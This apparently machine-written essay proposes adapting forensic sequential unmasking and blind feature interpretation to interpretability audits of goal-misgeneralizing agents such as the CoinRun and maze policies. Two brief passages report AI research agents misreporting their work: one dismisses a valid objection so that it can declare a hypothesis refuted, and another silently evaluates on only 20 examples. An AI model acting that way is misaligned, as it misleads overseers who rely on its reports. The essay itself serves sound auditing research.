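# Blinding practices from forensic science, clinical trials and particle physics, applied to interpretability claims about learned goals

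## How knowing the answer can shape an interpretability finding

Blinding means withholding a specific piece of information from someone until they have finished a specific step. In many drug trials, neither patients nor doctors know who is taking the drug. Some forensic laboratories don't show an examiner the suspect's fingerprints until the examiner has described the print from the scene, and some particle physicists settle their whole analysis before they look at the number it produces. All three fields use blinding because people who know what answer to expect tend to find it.

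Interpretability audits can have the same problem. An auditor examines a neural network's internals, usually together with its behaviour, and then states what the network has learned. When the claim is about a goal, the auditor has often already watched the network act or read a paper about it, and so has a fair idea of the conclusion before examining the internals.

### Learned goals and the tools for finding them

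A learned goal is the outcome toward which training has organised a network's behaviour, whether or not the developers intended it. A proxy goal is a learned goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues deliberately produced proxy goals. One of their agents played CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin, and during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as competently as before. They call the training reward, R, the intended objective and the reward the agent now appears to optimise, R′, the behavioural objective. For the two to differ, the training environment must be varied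 enough to teach robust skills, and there must be a proxy that correlates with R in training but not afterwards.

Nobody can tell a proxy goal from the intended one by watching the network under training conditions. The difference shows only on what *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls distinguishing levels, where the two goals require different actions. Even there, behaviour can fit more than one goal. The CoinRun agent's behaviour fits both "move right" and "move to a tall, left-facing wall", and Langosco and colleagues had to run further experiments before they could favour "move right".

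That is one reason to examine a model's internals. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict an agent's goals in new environments from its training history. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with internal ones, on the grounds that there is not yet an established method for reliably attributing goals to agents.

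Researchers mostly use four tools to study a network's internals. All four act on activations, the numbers the network computes on the way from input to output.

- A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations to test whether they encode some concept. As Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out, a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses.
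- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits activations into many features, each meant to stand for one recognisable thing. The split is not unique. *Position* (2026), which asks interpretability researchers to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, cites evidence that about a third of the features in a larger SAE are missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.
- Activation patching copies activations from one run of the network into another and measures how the output changes. The result can depend on which pair of inputs the researcher picked, a pitfall that Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, include in their list.
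- Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to see how behaviour changes. Lan and colleagues warn that its effect may weaken on inputs unlike the ones the researcher worked with.

Patching and steering show that a component matters, but they do not settle what it does because, as Hu and colleagues stress, a single intervention effect may be consistent with different accounts of the component's function. Someone has to choose among those accounts, and their expectations can influence the choice.

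### A maze agent whose habits were no secret

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents, drawn as mice, to find cheese in mazes. In the basic version, the cheese was always exactly in the top-right corner during training, and the trained agent kept going to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. They trained more agents with the cheese placed at random within a larger region in that corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the agent trained with a region of five squares by five. Its network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers.

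Mini and colleagues write that they chose this network because it pursues an unintended goal, so they knew before looking at any activations that the agent often heads for the corner. In mazes that forced a choice between cheese and corner, the agent still reached the cheese about 71% of the time. The study is a good example because they are unusually open about the decisions they made.

### Six choices, and how expectation enters each

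In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) borrow the phrase "researcher degrees of freedom" from psychology for decisions such as whether to exclude some observations or which measures to combine. An auditor of a learned goal has at least six such decisions to make.

Knowing the answer can affect which inputs a team studies. Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes. They discarded those without a "decision square", the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner split, and those with the cheese inside the old training region. That left 5,239 runs. The filter is sensible, because a maze without a fork can't show which destination the agent prefers. But it depends on the two destinations the team already had in mind. If the agent had some other habit that appeared mainly in mazes without a fork, these statistics would not show it. A footnote does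 mention mazes in which the agent goes to neither the cheese nor the corner.

Investigators can look for a learned goal in many parts of a network. Mini and colleagues looked about halfway through, at a layer with 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that lines up roughly with the maze. Another investigator, in a forum post called *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, started from the same known behaviour of the same network but settled on the last convolutional layer. The investigator compared two mazes that differ in one wall, so that the route to the cheese leads up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 differed greatly between them, and the investigator interpreted it as "go up".

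The two accounts are compatible, since a network may well represent positions in its middle layers and directions near its output. But someone who read only one account would get a different idea of where the goal is represented depending on which one it was. An auditor who expects the goal to be a position on a map has a reason to search the middle layers, where the maps are. In a worse case, described by Lan and colleagues, two peer-reviewed studies reached contradictory conclusions about one mechanism. A later paper found that both were partly right but could not be compared because of their experimental methods.

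**Feature.** Of the 128 channels in their layer, Mini and colleagues picked 11 as tracking the cheese, "by visual inspection". Leavitt and Morcos are hard on this way of working. Visual inspection invites cherry-picking, deliberate or not, and can act as a "Rorschach test" that reinforces what the researcher already believes. (Some visualisation methods give convincing pictures even of networks with random weights.)

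Mini and colleagues did go on to test their selection. They replaced the activations of the 11 channels with activations from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, a donor maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, and a donor maze with the cheese elsewhere should change a lot. Across 200 mazes the swap altered the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed and in 11% when they matched. That looks like solid support. An appendix gives a different measure, the average change in action probabilities over all open squares in 30 mazes:

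| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 chosen channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

On this measure the contrast shrinks. The chosen channels also disturb behaviour more than random ones do when the cheese has not moved, which should not happen if they only tracked the cheese. Mini and colleagues call the result somewhat weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate, and suggest that they may have selected channels with a large effect on actions. They also note that an average over all squares can hide a few large changes at pivotal squares. Both measures are defensible and the paper reports both, but someone had to choose which to present first.

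Mini and colleagues steered the agent by setting one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, and the agent often walked to the matching spot in the maze. They had tried a range of values and tuned this one by hand on a single maze. A researcher who knows the expected answer will judge a value too small if the agent ignores the edit and too large if it moves erratically, and will stop searching once the agent goes to the expected spot. Part of the success is then due to the search. The team later measured the effect over 100 mazes, so the result does not rest on the tuning maze alone, but they also report choosing the size of the edit to increase the effect they were measuring.

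An auditor can always run one more check, and whether they do tends to depend on whether the result surprised them. The investigator who found channel 121 reports triple-checking the figures for channel 73, because they were so similar to those for channel 121 that a coding error seemed likely. That was good practice, but results that look as expected rarely get the same scrutiny, so errors in the expected direction survive. Mini and colleagues stopped at 11 channels, knowing that they had not found everything. On 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average probability of 0.647 per step along the direct path to the target, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, so the network must contain other cheese-seeking machinery. The 11 channels track the cheese. The team also found a steering direction for the corner, the goal that first made the network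 interesting, but named no channels for it.

Mini and colleagues write of "goal representations" and an "internal motivational API", but an experiment in their appendix could support a plainer description. They computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze, and subtracting it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. This part of the network may therefore register where the cheese is, while whatever makes the agent go there lies later in the network. This perceptual reading does not quite fit either, because subtracting the vector and hiding the cheese led to different behaviour in a few mazes. A team that set out to find goals will naturally write "goal" where a sceptic with the same data might write "cheese detector".

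Loose wording also lets researchers replace a failed claim with a weaker one that passes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends setting numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that a claim that misses its threshold has failed in a specific way and "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form".

### Confirmation bias, hindsight bias and selective reporting

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability research, lists cherry-picking and confirmation bias among the factors that make networks look better understood than they are. Discussions of the subject tend to conflate several errors. Separating them is useful because blinding prevents only some of them.

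During the work, confirmation bias leads the auditor to look for evidence that fits the expected answer, give it more weight, and find reasons to set the rest aside. AI agents, which may well do the auditing, can show the same pattern. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek's V4 Pro model declared a hypothesis refuted because no classifier exceeded 85% accuracy on synthetic data the agent had made. In its log, the agent raised the right objection, that the synthetic data might be harder than real data, and called it plausible. It then dismissed the objection on three irrelevant grounds, even though an earlier version of its own data had yielded 100% accuracy.

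Hindsight bias sets in once the result is known. People who have learned an outcome overestimate how well they could have predicted it, so a method that told them nothing can seem to have confirmed what they knew. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), Alex Turner (who posts as TurnTrout), Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer explained that the members of the maze team had each written down predictions throughout the project to guard against this bias. They asked readers to do the same before seeing the findings, and promised to publish whether or not the results were impressive. Writing down a prediction does not blind the person making it, however. They asked readers how likely the team was to conclude that the network combines a cheese-seeking part with a corner-seeking part, and anyone who had seen the agent run could make a decent guess.

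Selective reporting happens during the write-up, when an auditor who has run several analyses, or one analysis on several datasets, reports only some of them. It requires no mistaken belief or bad motive. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an AI agent that was studying how a model predicts acronyms. Its instructions called for evaluating its circuit on the full dataset, but it used only the first 20 examples and did not mention this. Hiding the expected answer from the agent would not have prevented this. Even a fully blinded auditor can run ten analyses and report only the most striking. In the maze paper, by contrast, Mini and colleagues reported two failed interventions. Subtracting the cheese vector weakened cheese-seeking, but adding it did nothing. Adding a similar "top-right" vector strengthened corner-seeking, but subtracting it did nothing.

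### What a correct answer proves

An unblinded finding may still be correct. When Mini and colleagues edited an activation and the agent walked to the matching spot, their beliefs did not cause it to go there. Blinding affects how much the finding proves about the method, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose an auditor must name a network's goal from ten equally plausible candidates. She is right nine times in ten if her method works, and one time in ten if it is worthless and she is only guessing. A correct answer is then 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 times as likely if the method works as if it doesn't, which is fairly good evidence that the method works. If she is told the goal beforehand, she will name it almost every time with either method, so the ratio falls to about 1 and her correct answer is almost no evidence about the method. This matters most for networks whose goals nobody knows, which are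 the ones audits are ultimately for. The maze study cannot show whether the researchers would have found the right channels, or thought to look for them, in a network whose behaviour no one had described.

### Three roles and four questions

Blinding an audit involves three roles. The auditor is the person or AI agent who examines the network and states the finding. The custodian holds the hidden information and decides, by a fixed rule, when to release it. The scorer, also a person or an AI model, judges whether the finding is correct. Nobody hid anything from Mini and colleagues, so they had no custodian, and they scored their own findings.

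We can describe a blinding practice, whether it comes from a crime laboratory or a particle accelerator, by stating what the custodian hides, from whom, until which step is complete, and which error this prevents.

For the maze agent, the custodian might hide from the auditor where the cheese was in training and all recordings of the agent's runs. The auditor would see them only after submitting a list of channels and a written account of what they do. This would prevent the auditor from picking channels because they fit a familiar story. It would not prevent a generous scorer from accepting "tracks something in the upper part of the maze" as a description of corner-seeking, which would require a separate precaution.

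The scheme is also hard to enforce, because an auditor who has the network and a supply of mazes can run the agent and within minutes see it head for the corner. To prevent that, the custodian would have to hold back every maze in which the cheese and the corner lie in different directions. But the auditor will eventually need those mazes to distinguish a proxy goal from the intended one, so the custodian can only choose when to hand them over.

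## Sequential unmasking: releasing information to the auditor in a fixed order

Forensic laboratories face the same question of timing as the custodian of the maze agent. A fingerprint examiner must eventually see the suspect's print to compare it with the one from the crime scene, so the laboratory can only choose when to show it to her. In sequential unmasking, the examiner receives information in a fixed order and writes down her conclusions at each step before she receives more.

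### The Mayfield error

After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, senior FBI examiners wrongly declared with "100%" certainty that a fingerprint connected with the attack belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. In *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) go through the points at which expectation could have influenced the examiners' judgment.

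A database search had listed Mayfield's print as similar to the one from Madrid, and the rankings from such searches can sway an examiner. The examiners then studied the two prints side by side without first assessing each one alone. The Office of the Inspector General, which reviewed the case, concluded that this had probably encouraged circular reasoning. An examiner who knows which details to look for can find them in a blurred mark and then count them as evidence of a match. According to Quigley-McBride and colleagues, the examiners also knew that Mayfield was on an FBI watch list. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), a summary from a publicly funded forensic research centre, adds that he was on the list because he had represented someone accused of terrorist activities. The examiners who verified the match already knew their colleague's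 conclusion, so their agreement added little evidence.

An auditor who has watched the maze agent run to the corner may read corner-seeking into an ambiguous channel in much the same way.

### Examiners who contradicted themselves

We can't tell from one famous mistake how often context changes a decision. Itiel Dror of University College London and his colleagues tried to find out in two experiments, both published in 2006, one with five working fingerprint examiners and the other with six. The examiners judged pairs of prints from their own earlier cases again, this time with misleading information, such as that the suspect had a verified alibi.

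The figures for the six examiners appear in an exchange of letters that followed Krane, Ford and colleagues' *Sequential Unmasking* (2008), which first proposed the procedure. The examiners revisited 24 pairs they had once attributed to the same person and 24 they had ruled out. They changed five of the 24 identifications, four to exclusions and one to "cannot decide", and changed one of the 24 exclusions to an identification.

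That makes six changes in 48 decisions, or 12.5%. This figure needs a baseline, because examiners are sometimes inconsistent even when nobody misleads them. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which experts who saw the same prints twice reached different conclusions 10% of the time. The raw total is therefore weak evidence of how much of the change was due to context.

Brent Ostrum, a document examiner at the Canadian border agency, made a wider criticism of the proposal's evidence in his commentary. Krane and colleagues had cited eight studies as confirmation that expectations influence forensic work. Ostrum read all eight and found that several had tested students, one merely reanalysed Dror's two small experiments, and a study of 180 mental health experts had found no significant bias. Another, which tested 48 forensic science students on fingerprints, also found no effect of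 context. He agreed that Dror's experiments showed some influence, but said its nature and limits were unclear.

Krane and colleagues replied that some of the students were better qualified than Ostrum supposed. In a 1984 handwriting experiment, four of the twelve participants were document examiners whom courts had accepted as experts, and the other eight had finished their training. Six participants received three forged cheques, handwriting from one suspect and potentially biasing information about the case. Four of them wrongly concluded that the suspect had written the signatures, one was undecided and one was right. The other six received the same cheques with handwriting from three suspects and no biasing information, and all six were right. Because the groups differed in two ways, we can't tell how much of the difference in results came from the biasing information and how much from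 having only one suspect to consider.

The reply also argued that even one false identification in 48 decisions, about 2%, would justify a precaution. Whether it would depends on the precaution's cost, which Krane and colleagues put at virtually nothing for theirs. Ostrum wanted more research before anyone changed laboratory practice. A point from Jeffrey Wells, a biologist who commented separately, is harder to answer. He wrote that nobody had measured how often DNA analysts are biased, so a laboratory that adopted the procedure would not know whether it had helped.

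Later work on faces supports the findings of Dror's experiments. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), participants compared an unknown perpetrator's face with three possible matches. The experimenters had randomly assigned one of the three a history of similar crimes, and participants judged that person to look more like the perpetrator. So there is good reason to think that expectation can change a comparison, but the evidence on how often it changes trained examiners' decisions in real cases is much weaker.

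### How the procedure developed

Krane and colleagues designed the 2008 version for DNA analysis. Analysts often interpret samples that are damaged, very small or mixed from several people, and they can disagree about which genetic variants, called alleles, are present. An analyst who knows the suspect's alleles may read a faint signal as one of them.

Under the proposal, the analyst first examines the crime scene sample by itself. She records which alleles it contains, how many people contributed to it and how likely the test is to have missed something. She also lists the alleles that would include or exclude a person as a contributor. She then sees the profile of anyone whose DNA she would expect to find, such as the victim, and updates the list. Next she calculates what share of the relevant populations would fit, and only after that does she see the suspect's profile.

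Someone else has to withhold the information in the meantime. Krane and colleagues give this job to a case manager, a qualified person who knows the facts of the case, decides what to test and how, and keeps irrelevant facts from the analyst. Unlike a custodian who only guards a secret, the case manager needs to know how to choose a test. Because case managers might let information slip, Krane and colleagues also suggest a firewall between them and the analysts.

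*Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) kept the order but changed the rules for revising a first reading. The 2008 version let examiners revise theirs as much as they liked after seeing the suspect's sample, provided they documented the changes. Dror and colleagues objected that documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. They didn't want to forbid changes, though, because the second sample can alert examiners to something they missed in the first.

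Their version, linear sequential unmasking, offers several compromises. A laboratory can cap the number of changes examiners make to their first reading, or let them add to it but delete nothing. It can also make the rule depend on how sure the examiner was of each judgement, which she records before she sees the suspect's sample. She may later revise a tentative judgement fairly easily, but revising a confident one triggers a review by another examiner who doesn't know the result. A stricter laboratory could prohibit revising confident judgements. If her confidence is low throughout, the laboratory can have several examiners read the mark independently before any of them sees the suspect's print. Dror and colleagues mention an FBI study in which an examiner who made an erroneous identification had substantially revised the original reading after seeing the reference print.

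Both versions suit tasks in which an examiner compares two things. Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, extended the idea to any forensic decision, on the grounds that people can reach different conclusions from the same information when it comes in a different order. The expanded version orders information by three criteria:

- Biasing power is how strongly the information pushes the examiner towards a particular conclusion. *Operation makalu air crash* gives an example from the identification of victims by their teeth. An examiner who already knows that a missing passenger had a gap between the upper front teeth may be biased when she examines a body.
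- Objectivity is the extent to which different people would take the information to mean the same thing.
- Relevance is how essential the information is to the task.

Examiners should start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. Quigley-McBride and colleagues designed a worksheet for this, in which the user describes a piece of information and its source, rates it from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and notes how to limit any harm it might do. They also published example ratings, informed by experiments. These rate subjectivity and irrelevance instead of objectivity and relevance, so that a high number is always a reason for caution.

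| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| The suspect's sample, compared in the standard way | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Results of similar past cases | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Another examiner's decision on the same material | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| An explicit suggestion of the right conclusion | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| The suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

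The suspect's sample has high biasing power but is essential, so the laboratory can only delay showing it to the examiner. A confession is even more biasing and is of no use to a fingerprint examiner, so she should never hear of it. But the three criteria can conflict, and the worksheet has no formula for combining them, so someone still has to decide how much bias to accept in exchange for relevant information.

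### What laboratories have learned from using it

Several laboratories have adopted parts of this. In their reply to Ostrum, Krane and colleagues mention crime laboratories that already used sequential unmasking. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) quotes a statement that the FBI laboratory's move to a linear approach was at least partly a response to the Inspector General's findings on Mayfield. *Science serving justice*, a review of forensic practice in Africa, mentions a team that developed and implemented a tool for managing bias, in part by removing irrelevant case information. In 2022, however, Quigley-McBride and colleagues wrote that discussion of the method had been conceptual and that laboratories had to work out the details themselves.

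None of these accounts compares error rates with and without the procedure, as Wells asked. A programme in Houston comes somewhat closer, although it concerns the verification of results and not the order of information. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* reports that a second firearms examiner re-examined 40 cases without knowing the first examiner's conclusion. The two disagreed about at least one item in eight of the cases, and each time they agreed on an answer after discussion. This rate of one case in five suggests that a second opinion is more useful when the second examiner doesn't know the first one. But without a matching figure for verifiers who did know, we can't tell how many of the disagreements were found because of blinding.

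*Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* tested whether the order of information affects how people classify deaths. Participants had to determine the manner of death in cases of a single gunshot wound, and some saw the autopsy findings before the surrounding circumstances. When the circumstances pointed elsewhere, they changed their first conclusion to fit, so the order made little difference in the end. This may have been reasonable, because one gunshot wound can look much the same in a suicide and a homicide. Still, the result shows that a fixed order protects the first judgement but not necessarily the final one. If the later information is strong enough, people abandon their first judgement, and only the record of it remains.

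### Whether examiners need the context

Some forensic scientists object that context can be the most important evidence. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in *Letter to the Editor re: Dror and Kukucka*, use the death of George Floyd as their example. The pathologist who carried out the autopsy chose not to watch the widely seen video of the arrest first, saying this would avoid bias. Freeman and Strömmer consider that choice potentially disastrous. The autopsy found fentanyl and heart disease but no overt injury to the airway, and only someone who knew about the nine minutes of restraint could interpret those findings properly. They think the investigation of a sudden death in custody should start with the circumstances.

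*Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024) recommends the reverse. A pathologist should examine the body first, since it is objective, relevant and minimally biasing, and learn the circumstances afterwards. Defenders of sequential unmasking can also point out that it doesn't hide relevant evidence from the pathologist, because she still watches the video before she signs the report. But this doesn't fully answer the complaint about timing, because what a pathologist looks for depends on what she thinks happened, and a body can't always be examined afresh. Krane and colleagues had partly anticipated this problem in 2008, when they let the case manager, who knows the context, choose the tests.

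Freeman and Strömmer also suggest a check: change the identities in the story and leave the physical facts alone. They imagine a muscular man kneeling on the neck of a slight, handcuffed woman with prescribed fentanyl in her blood, and ask whether anyone would then list the drug as a cause of death. If the answer changes with the identities, the identities are biasing the conclusion. An auditor could run the same check on a network by asking whether she would still read a channel as "goal" if the identical activations came from a model with no reputation for pursuing the wrong goal.

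### Interpreting features without reading the text

The closest precedent in interpretability comes from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), which mainly studies small language models such as GPT2-small, which has 12 layers. Each layer contains an MLP, a component that processes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with many neurons active at once. A transcoder is a wider substitute for the MLP, trained to give nearly the same output with only a few active units. Each unit is a feature, as in a sparse autoencoder.

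Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Dunefsky and colleagues saw two dangers in reading them before tracing how the model computes the feature. Someone who has read the passages may look only for circuits (sets of connected components) that fit them. And if a faulty tracing method also yields spurious explanations, they may ignore those and overrate the method. So the team picked features at random from the ninth layer and tried to work out what each one responded to without seeing the text.

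They could do this because the contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is a product of two numbers:

contribution = z × (d · e)

Here z is the earlier feature's activation on the current input, d is the vector that feature writes into the network, and e is the vector that the later feature reads. The second factor, d · e, depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every input. The weights can also link a feature to words. Multiplying the vector that a feature reads by the model's table of token vectors scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly it directly drives the feature. Dunefsky and colleagues call this a de-embedding. For one first-layer feature, the top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Polish surnames.

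The rules hid the tokens of every prompt, and the researchers could refer to prompts only by number. They could compute activations and circuits on a hidden prompt and use anything that depended only on the weights.

For example, the researchers computed feature 355's activation on the first 12,800 prompts and chose one of the strongest, token 37 of prompt 5701. Two first-layer features whose de-embeddings were variants of a semicolon contributed heavily from token 37 itself. A feature for years such as 1973 contributed from token 36. A feature from token 35 led back to surnames, both Eastern European and English, and another from token 31 indicated an opening bracket. On a second prompt, the contributing features were again for a bracket, a year and a semicolon, along with one for words such as "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer".

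The researchers looked at the text only after concluding that feature 355 responds to semicolons in academic citations. Token 37 turned out to be the semicolon in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Many of the strongest examples also had a comma before the year, which had not appeared in the circuits. The researchers tested a citation with the comma and one without it, and the feature activated almost equally, at 12.5 and 12.1, so the comma's absence from the circuits was correct.

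The blinding was incomplete, however, because first-layer features often stand for single tokens, and anyone who knows which of them are active can reconstruct much of the hidden prompt. In most of the studies, the researchers therefore also barred themselves from using any information about which first-layer features were active on a prompt, though they could still follow connections to those features through the weights.

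| Feature | Restricted | Hypothesis before reading the text | What the text showed | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 355 | No | Semicolons in academic citations | The same | Success |
| 235 | No | Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
| 1447 | Yes | The word "All" | The same | Success |
| 6569 | Yes | "Told" or "said in an interview" | The same | Success |
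| 4911 | Yes | "Though" or "although" opening a clause | The same | Success |
| 6414 | Yes | Largely uninterpretable, sometimes Cyrillic text | The same | Success |
| 2725 | Yes | Not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal language | Not offering or providing things in general | Mostly a success |
| 479 | Yes | Phrases like "with a total estimated" | A looser pattern of local context | Failure |
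| 9030 | Yes | "Biology" as a subject of study | Scientific subjects in general | Failure |

The paper first gives the number of studies as nine, then as eight, six of them restricted. The full list has nine, seven of them restricted. Of these nine, five succeeded, two nearly succeeded and two failed. Both failures were restricted studies.

This is encouraging, since a random guess would almost never hit on semicolons in citations. But nine features is a small sample, and the researchers judged their own hypotheses after reading the answer. They counted "largely uninterpretable" as a success, which another scorer might not. They also enforced the rules on themselves, with no separate custodian. (Elsewhere in the paper they hid which of two tools each feature came from while they rated it, a different kind of blinding.)

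The mistakes are as useful as the successes. For feature 9030, the researchers settled on one school subject when the feature responds to several, and for feature 235, they expected synonyms that never appeared. After reading the text for feature 235, they also noticed that it activated at 20.0 on "He was caught" but at only 0.8 on "He caught the ball", a distinction they had missed. When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLPs, the figures were 16.5 and 9.0. The transcoders had blurred the difference, which the researchers learned only by going back to the original model.

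Feature 479 illustrates why a written hypothesis matters. After seeing the text, the researchers remarked that the heavy involvement of attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, might have revealed the answer. They may be right, but such clues look plainer in hindsight, and their recorded guess at the time was "with a total estimated".

### An order for auditing a learned goal

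In a transcoder study the hidden answer is the text that activates a feature, whereas in a goal audit it is mostly what the network does. The goal auditor can therefore usually see the inputs but must not see the network's behaviour. A custodian could release the information in five steps.

| Release | What the auditor receives | What she files before the next release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights | The architecture, and the results of calculations on the weights | Components worth investigating, and what might activate them |
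| 2. Activations on neutral inputs | Activations from the early and middle layers, on inputs chosen without regard to the suspected goal | Candidate goals, the components involved, and her confidence in each |
| 3. Behaviour | Recordings of the network, including cases where the candidate goals conflict | A revised finding, with a reason for every change |
| 4. Training history | The environments, data and rewards used in training | A final finding |
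| 5. The developer's suspicion | What the developers think the network has learned | Comments only |

The weights come first because they don't suggest any particular goal. The developer's suspicion should come last, since it resembles the "explicit suggestion of the right conclusion" that Quigley-McBride and colleagues rated 4, 4 and 5, and the auditor doesn't need it to interpret the network. If it contains facts she needs, such as a report of odd behaviour, the custodian can include those facts in the third release without the opinion.

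The middle of the order is more debatable. Training history is objective, but it can give the answer away to an auditor who hasn't examined the network's internals. An auditor who reads that the coin in CoinRun was always at the right-hand end will suspect that the agent has learned to go right. Behaviour gives away at least as much, but it comes earlier here because it is evidence of what this particular network does, whereas training history only suggests what a network might have learned.

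An auditor could object, as Freeman and Strömmer did, that behaviour should come first. The finding is a claim about behaviour, so behaviour is arguably to a goal audit what the video was to the Floyd autopsy. The objection is fair if the only aim is to decide whether a model is safe to use, and nobody should decide that before seeing everything. But many audits are also supposed to show that the internal evidence adds something, particularly for models whose behaviour might mislead, and the finding filed after the second release is the one that counts for that purpose. A developer can use that finding to judge the tools and still base the safety decision on the last one.

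An auditor who had never seen the maze agent move could probably have found the same cheese-tracking channels as Mini and colleagues, and she might well have recorded "reaches the cheese" as the goal. She would then have seen the agent run past the cheese to the corner, which would have shown that inspecting those channels reveals the cheese as a destination but not the corner.

One of the 2015 options for changes lets examiners add to their first reading but not delete from it. That works for fingerprint details, but an auditor who can keep adding candidate goals will eventually include the right one. If the auditor in the earlier example may name three of the ten goals, a guesser succeeds three times in ten. Even a perfect method is then only about 3.3 times (1 ÷ 0.3) as likely to succeed as guesswork, well below the earlier ratio of nine. So the custodian should limit the number of candidates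 and make the auditor divide her confidence among them. A change to a finding she held with high confidence could go to a second auditor who hasn't yet seen the behaviour.

### Choosing inputs already takes a hypothesis

The second release assumes that someone can choose neutral inputs, which many of the usual tools make difficult. To train a probe for "distance to the corner", an auditor must already suspect that the corner matters, because she needs examples labelled with that distance. Activation patching requires two inputs that differ in the respect she is testing. To compute a steering direction, she typically compares inputs with and without a particular item, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese.

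A random sample avoids this, but if a network pursues its proxy goal only in rare circumstances, a thousand ordinary inputs may not activate the relevant features. The auditor would then report finding nothing, and the custodian should not conclude from this that the goal is absent.

One remedy is to let the auditor form her own hypotheses. After the first release, she lists what she wants to test and asks the custodian for suitable inputs. Her choice of inputs then reflects an expectation, but she derived it from the weights and wrote it down, rather than getting it from the developers. The transcoder studies show that a language model's weights can yield quite specific hypotheses. The maze network has no vocabulary to de-embed into, so an auditor would probably learn much less from the first release.

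Another remedy comes from the 2008 proposal, in which a case manager who knows the context chooses the tests. Similarly, a custodian who knows the suspected goal could choose the inputs. But the chosen inputs can reveal that goal. If every maze has a fork between the cheese and the top-right corner, a competent auditor will notice. The custodian would have to include enough mazes that test other possible habits, such as following the left wall or avoiding dead ends, that the suspected goal doesn't stand out, and the auditor would have to analyse all of them.

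Activations can also leak information. In the transcoder studies, early features revealed the prompt. In a goal audit, late layers can reveal the behaviour, because a network's last activations are its decision or directly determine it. An auditor who could see the maze network's "go up" channel could follow some of the agent's moves without a recording. The second release therefore covers only early and middle layers. As a result, the auditor can't find goal-related machinery near the output until she has seen the behaviour.

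The auditor can't have a copy of the network, because she could run it and get results out of order. The custodian would have to keep the model on a server that performs only the permitted calculations and logs each request. If the model is already public, the custodian would also have to trust the auditor not to download it.

### What it costs

Krane and colleagues could say that sequential unmasking adds virtually no work for DNA analysts, because they already interpret the crime-scene sample and compare it with the suspect's, and the procedure only changes the order of these steps. It would add more work to an audit of a learned goal.

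Sequential unmasking needs a second skilled person, because the custodian who chooses inputs and decoys must understand the network about as well as the auditor. In a team of two, this leaves only the auditor to do the analysis, since the custodian knows the answer. Someone must also build the server and decide which calculations it permits. The auditor loses time whenever she has to stop and write a finding, and she loses more in the first two steps if she follows a hypothesis that a minute of watching the network would have ruled out.

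The auditor still sees everything relevant before she makes her final finding. But she may have little time or energy left by then, and an early mistake can persist. Once she has written down a conclusion about the model's goal, she may defend it against the behaviour she sees later. The participants in the gunshot study, however, gave up their first conclusion readily, perhaps too readily.

Much of this becomes easier when AI agents do the auditing. A developer can give one copy of an agent the full background and another only the weights and neutral activations, then compare their findings. Repeating this over many networks would amount to running Dror's experiment with far more than six examiners, and would measure how much the hidden information changes the findings. Wells complained that nobody knew this for DNA analysts. The method would work only with networks the agents had not already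 read about. The maze agent would be a poor choice because a published paper and several forum posts describe it.

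## Blind proficiency tests: planting cases whose answer is known

A laboratory can control what its examiners see and still not know how often they are wrong, because real cases come with no confirmed answers to check against. To measure the error rate, someone has to make up cases with known answers and give them to the examiners.

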